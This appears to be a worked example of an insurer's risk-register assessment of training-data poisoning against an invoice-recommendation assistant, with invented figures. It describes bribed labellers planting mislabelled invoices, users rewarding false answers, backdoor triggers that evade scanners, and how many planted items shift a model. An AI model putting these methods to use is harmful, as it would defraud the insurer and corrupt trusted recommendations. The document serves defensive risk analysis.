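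The poisoned base model is harder to rule out. The supplier's scan and the insurer's own both came back clean, but both used Microsoft's method, which begins by letting the model write freely in the hope that it will repeat poisoned examples. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* tried this kind of unprompted sampling on a model with a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 outputs was related to the backdoor. This was a difficult case, because the trigger was a manner of speaking and Microsoft designed its scanner for fixed phrases. An attacker could also choose a trigger of this kind, so a clean scan doesn't show that the base model is free of backdoors.

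Only the supplier knows what went into the original training data, so the team refers this candidate to the supplier with three questions. Where did the data come from? Which planted backdoors has the scan found in trials? Will the supplier sign its model files, as OWASP suggests customers should require? A signature would rule out later tampering, but not poisoned training data. The head of procurement is responsible for getting answers by the end of March. If the answers are poor, the insurer has to decide whether to keep the model, because it would still bear the loss.

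### Merging the colluding users

The two dishonest handlers the fraud team remembered had approved padded invoices themselves, which charge for work nobody did. They did not need to corrupt an AI model to do this. But a handler who did corrupt one could cause honest colleagues to pay such invoices too.

A user can reward the assistant's answers but can't write them. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) got round this by asking a model to choose at random between a true and a false answer, then rewarding the false one whenever it came up. They planted 200 such examples in a training set of 2,000. Afterwards, the model chose false statements about invented creatures in 51% to 65% of multiple-choice questions, up from 5%. On open questions, it gave its old answers unless the researchers planted far more examples.

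These results apply to different departments, so they don't contradict each other as the analyst first thought. An invoice recommendation is a choice between three fixed answers, so the multiple-choice result is the better guide for claims. Customer service mostly answers open questions, where the attack was weaker, although the same method made the model write insecure code in 60% of open-ended tasks. Hillel and colleagues suspect that it is easier to strengthen something a model already does than to teach it a new fact. That would apply to payment recommendations, which the assistant already makes.

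The insurer's pipeline was the main obstacle. The engineer used a test account to reward 200 wrong answers, but only eight reached the training set, because the pipeline removes near-duplicates and takes at most ten answers per user each quarter. At that rate, four handlers would have to collude to plant 30.

The team merges this candidate with the contractor scenario. In both, a repair firm pays someone to make the assistant recommend its invoices, and the insurer loses the same money. Separate entries would count that loss twice. The ratings stay in the merged scenario as a second route, with their own probability.

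### The contractor scenario in full

The owner of a chain of body shops bribes a worker at the insurer's labelling contractor. Workers choose their cases from a shared queue, so the bribed worker can search for the chain's invoices. In the eight weeks before a quarterly fine-tuning run, he labels about thirty padded invoices "pay" when the guidance calls for a query. The contractor's supervisor checks one label in ten and attributes the two or three mistakes she finds to carelessness. The updated assistant is then more likely to recommend paying the chain's padded invoices. Claims handlers follow most of its recommendations on invoices under $5,000, so the insurer overpays the chain until finance reviews repair costs, up to a year later.

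The worker is an outsider with legitimate access, and his aim is to earn the bribe. The scenario needs no trigger because the chain's invoices arrive anyway. The bad examples stay in the training set for four quarters, so a worker who mislabels 30 a quarter could build up 120 of them in a year.

Souly and colleagues mention attackers infiltrating the contractors who supply fine-tuning data, but add that the practical feasibility of this is less studied than that of poisoning web pages. The insurer therefore has to supply most of the evidence itself.

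### A test with 30 and 120 planted items

Before the test, the engineer had only other people's experiments to go on, and none of them matched the scenario closely.

In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) studied an attack with a similar aim and no trigger. They added 10 examples to 1,000 ordinary ones so that a model would mention a chosen kind of year, animal, place or person whenever it wrote a poem. Across 12 models and 16 versions of the attack, the models did so 38.8% of the time on average, and their scores on standard tests moved by only about a percentage point. On two storytelling tasks, the averages were 22.0% and 12.3%. But writing a poem is very different from judging an invoice, and the ten examples made up 1% of the data, whereas thirty examples would make up 0.05% of the insurer's.

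Another experiment used a task closer to the insurer's. Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025), in *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, fine-tuned two models to sort security alerts into malicious and harmless. They included 100 malicious alerts from a user called Alice with the label "harmless". Afterwards, both models cleared every malicious alert from Alice in the test. The result may not carry over to a repair chain that wants its invoices cleared in the same way, because Alice's alerts made up about 9% of the training data.

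Share may matter less than number, as the backdoor experiments suggested. For the fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 Turbo, Souly and colleagues fitted

$$\text{success rate} \approx \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{\beta}},$$

where $n$ is the size of the training set and $\beta$ the number of poisoned examples. With 30 in 60,000, this gives about 65%, and their formula for Llama 3.1 gives about 76%. The GPT-3.5 formula looks generous, since it implies that fewer than 40 examples would take the success rate past 80%, while the researchers report needing 50 to 90. Both formulas also describe backdoors, and a success rate on prompts isn't the same as the chance that an attack works at all. For want of anything better, the engineer wrote down 0.7 as the chance that thirty planted invoices would noticeably shift the assistant.

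She then trained 20 copies of the assistant on isolated machines. Five were clean, ten had 30 planted invoices from an invented repair chain in their training data, and five had 120. The planted invoices replaced ordinary examples, so every training set still had 60,000 items. She also shuffled the data as the live run does, because Souly and colleagues found that an attack's success depends on whether the planted examples come early, late or throughout.

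Each copy then judged 400 padded invoices from the invented chain, all of which a handler should query. The team had agreed beforehand to call a copy "shifted" if its share of "pay" recommendations was at least 10 percentage points above the clean average.

| Planted items (invented results) | Share of the data | "Pay" on padded invoices, average | Lowest and highest copy | Copies that shifted | Ordinary accuracy |
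|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 12% | 9% to 15% | 0 of 5 | 94% |
| 30 | 0.05% | 17% | 10% to 38% | 2 of 10 | 94% |
| 120 | 0.2% | 53% | 36% to 71% | 5 of 5 | 94% |

Comparison with the clean copies is essential because even they passed 12% of the padded invoices. In Karlsen and Eilertsen's security experiment, clean fine-tuned models wrongly cleared 20% and 71% of Alice's malicious alerts.

Thirty items roughly tripled the share of padded invoices that got through in two of the ten copies and did nothing in the rest. A hundred and twenty items worked every time. The published formulas had suggested that 30 would usually be enough, but the team gives more weight to its own test because it used the insurer's own model, data and training settings. It doesn't dismiss the formulas entirely, because with only ten copies, the 95% range for the true success rate with 30 items runs from about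 3% to 56%.

### How many planted items get through?

The test put the items straight into the training set, which a bribed worker can't do. *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (2026) criticises earlier studies for assuming that poisoned data goes directly into training, when many real pipelines first select data by quality. The insurer's estimate therefore treats getting through the checks as a separate step.

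With the permission of the contractor's director, ten workers each submitted a batch of 30 marked examples from another invented repair firm. The supervisor, who didn't know about the test, queried four of the batches. The other six reached the training set, and the engineer removed them before the training run. A worker who tries this once therefore has about a 60% chance of getting his examples through.

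A worker who carries on for a year has to get past the supervisor four times. If her checks were independent of one another, his chance would be $0.6^4$, or 13%. If whatever she misses once she always misses, it would stay at 60%. The team settles on 25%, and guesses that one dishonest worker in four would be so patient. The chance that the planted items reach the training set is then

$$0.75 \times 0.6 + 0.25 \times 0.25 \approx 0.51,$$

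which the team rounds to 0.5.

Few patient attackers get through, so they account for only about one in eight of the successful attempts. This matters for the next step, where the team combines the two doses. It uses 0.2 for 30 items, from the two copies in ten, and 0.9 for 120 items, because five successes out of five don't prove that such an attack always works:

$$\tfrac{7}{8} \times 0.2 + \tfrac{1}{8} \times 0.9 \approx 0.29.$$

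The chance that the planted items noticeably shift the assistant therefore falls from 0.7 to about 0.3.

### From 4.2% to 1.8% a year

The full calculation has four steps, and each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

| Step (invented estimates) | What it means | Before the test | After the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt | In a given year, a contractor's worker tries to plant examples for a repair firm | 0.2 | 0.2 |
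| Entry | Enough of them get past the checks and into the training set | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shift | The assistant recommends paying noticeably more of the firm's padded invoices | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Payment | Handlers follow the recommendations, and nobody notices for at least a quarter | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| All four | | 0.042 | 0.018 |

The test lowers the yearly likelihood from 4.2% to

$$0.2 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 \times 0.6 = 0.018,$$

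or roughly once in 56 years.

In the past five years, the contractor has dismissed one worker for taking money to change labels, which suggests the 0.2. But this is only one case, and it was on a job for another client. The next dishonest worker might also change another client's labels.

The last step caused the sharpest disagreement in the workshop. The head of claims insisted that handlers check every invoice, as the procedure requires. But according to the claims system's log, handlers override one recommendation in ten for invoices under $5,000 and typically decide within 20 seconds, which is hardly long enough to compare an invoice with photographs of the damage. The estimate is therefore based more on the log than on the procedure, but it still isn't close to 1, because a policyholder may question a bill or a handler may know the chain's reputation.

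The ratings route adds very little to the total. With a 5% chance that handlers try it, a 10% chance that they get enough answers into the training set, and the same probabilities for the last two steps, its yearly likelihood is $0.05 \times 0.1 \times 0.3 \times 0.6$, or about 0.1%. The two routes together come to about 1.9%.

### What it would cost

ISACA's sample risk statements include response costs, reputation damage and litigation among the consequences of an attack. The team adds the overpaid invoices and leaves reputation damage out of the total because nobody could justify a figure for it.

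| Loss (invented) | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time before anyone notices | 3 months | 9 months | 12 months |
| Overpaid invoices | $30,000 | $100,000 | $400,000 |
| Investigation and review of past invoices | $80,000 | $150,000 | $300,000 |
| Retraining, and checking invoices by hand meanwhile | $40,000 | $100,000 | $250,000 |
| Legal disputes | $0 | $50,000 | $550,000 |
| Total | $150,000 | $400,000 | $1,500,000 |

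For the central case, the team assumes that the chain sends 600 padded invoices in nine months, each about $800 too high. The two shifted copies in the test passed 23 percentage points more of them than the clean copies did, and handlers follow nine recommendations in ten:

$$600 \times 0.23 \times 0.9 \times \$800 \approx \$99{,}000.$$

The high case uses the stronger bias from 120 planted items and assumes that the owner, seeing his invoices go through, pads 1,400 of them in a year. In all three cases, the overpayment is less than a third of the total. In the low and central cases, investigating and reviewing past invoices costs more than the fraud. The insurer could reduce that cost by keeping clear records of which version of the assistant judged which invoice.

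With the central loss, the labelling route costs $0.018 \times \$400{,}000$, or $7,200, in an average year.

### Which estimate matters most

The team varies one estimate at a time and keeps the other three fixed. The ranges for entry and shift reflect the small number of batches and copies tested. The ranges for attempt and payment run from the lowest to the highest figure that anyone on the team defended.

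| Estimate varied (invented) | Range | Yearly likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt | 0.02 to 0.4 | 0.2% to 3.6% |
| Entry | 0.26 to 0.72 | 0.9% to 2.6% |
| Shift | 0.13 to 0.60 | 0.8% to 3.6% |
| Payment | 0.4 to 0.8 | 1.2% to 2.4% |

The chance of an attempt matters most, since it changes the result by a factor of 20. The shift is second, changing it by a factor of between four and five. The likelihood would be about 0.03% if all four estimates were at their lowest and about 14% if all four were at their highest, but they are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction.

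More tests would narrow the range for the shift but not for the attempt, which the contractor's manager estimates at 0.02 and the insurer's fraud investigator at 0.4. The manager is thinking of his own workers, most of whom he hired, while the investigator is thinking of repair firms, which she has investigated for eleven years. The team keeps its estimate of 0.2 and asks whether the disagreement affects any decision.

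The contractor offers to assign cases at random but would charge an extra $4,000 a year, because workers are slower when they can't choose their cases. Each quarter's batch contains about 40 padded invoices from the chain. If these were assigned at random among 20 workers, each would get about two, so a dishonest worker would need many accomplices to plant 30. The team estimates that random assignment would cut the chance of entry from 0.5 to 0.1 and the yearly likelihood from 1.8% to about 0.4%.

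If $a$ is the chance of an attempt, random assignment saves 80% of the average yearly loss, and it pays for itself when

$$0.8 \times a \times 0.5 \times 0.3 \times 0.6 \times \$400{,}000 > \$4{,}000,$$

which means when $a$ is above about 0.14. On the manager's estimate it is a waste of money, and on the investigator's it is a bargain. The chief claims officer, who accepts the remaining risk, decides to buy it. Her reason is that it also protects against other firms with the same idea and against honest workers who develop a soft spot for a repairer they see every day.

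The engineer has two cheaper ideas to test first on more copies. She currently fine-tunes with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, and measures the training error only on the answers. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, both choices helped the attacker. Attacks succeeded 43.1% of the time with LoRA and 4.7% when the researchers trained all the parameters. Measuring the error over the whole example, including the instruction, cut the average success rate from 38.6% to 17.7%. Nobody knows whether either change would help as much with invoices, and training all the parameters needs far more computing. Measuring the error differently takes almost no extra computing, so she starts with that.

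For the ratings, the team follows OWASP's advice on the feedback data behind AI agents. The insurer will restrict who can edit the collected ratings, keep every version, and have different people prepare, review and release them.

### The register entry

| Field | Entry (all figures invented) |
|---|---|
| Risk statement | A labelling worker or claims handler in the pay of a repair firm corrupts the integrity of the assistant's invoice recommendations by planting training examples, resulting in overpaid claims |
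| Owner | Data engineering manager |
| Accepts the remaining risk | Chief claims officer |
| Likelihood | 1.9% a year: 1.8% through labelling, 0.1% through ratings. Labelling ranges from 0.2% to 3.6%, depending mainly on the chance of an attempt |
| Loss | $150,000 to $1.5 million; central estimate $400,000, without damage to reputation |
| Evidence for attempt (0.2) | Weak. The contractor dismissed one worker in five years for selling labels, on another client's job. Two of the insurer's own handlers took money from repairers in the same period |
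| Evidence for entry (0.5) | Fair. Six of ten marked batches of 30 passed the supervisor. Nobody has tested a worker who carries on for a year |
| Evidence for shift (0.3) | Fair. Two of ten copies shifted with 30 planted items, and five of five with 120. Published formulas for backdoors suggest a higher figure |
| Evidence for payment (0.6) | Good on handlers' habits, from the claims log. Weak on how soon anyone would notice |
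| Treatment | Random assignment of cases from the January batch. The likelihood stays at 1.9% until the engineer has repeated the marked-batch test under the new system |
| Dissent | The contractor's manager puts the chance of an attempt at 0.02, because he knows his workers. The fraud investigator puts it at 0.4, because repair firms have bribed everyone else who approves invoices. The model engineer thinks that a worker who wrote persuasive explanations might need fewer than 30 examples |
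| Reopen at once if | The contractor subcontracts, changes its checks or dismisses a worker for dishonesty; the insurer changes the base model, the training settings or the limit of ten ratings per user; handlers start following recommendations on invoices over $5,000; another insurer reports bribed labellers; researchers shift a model's decisions with fewer than 30 examples and no trigger; or one repair firm's average invoice rises 15% above that of similar firms |
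| Linked items | Poisoned base model: with the supplier, owned by the head of procurement, answers due 31 March. Public repair manuals: dropped because training uses a saved copy; reopen if anyone downloads a new one. Competitor: dropped because rivals can't add training data; reopen if the insurer starts training on customers' conversations |
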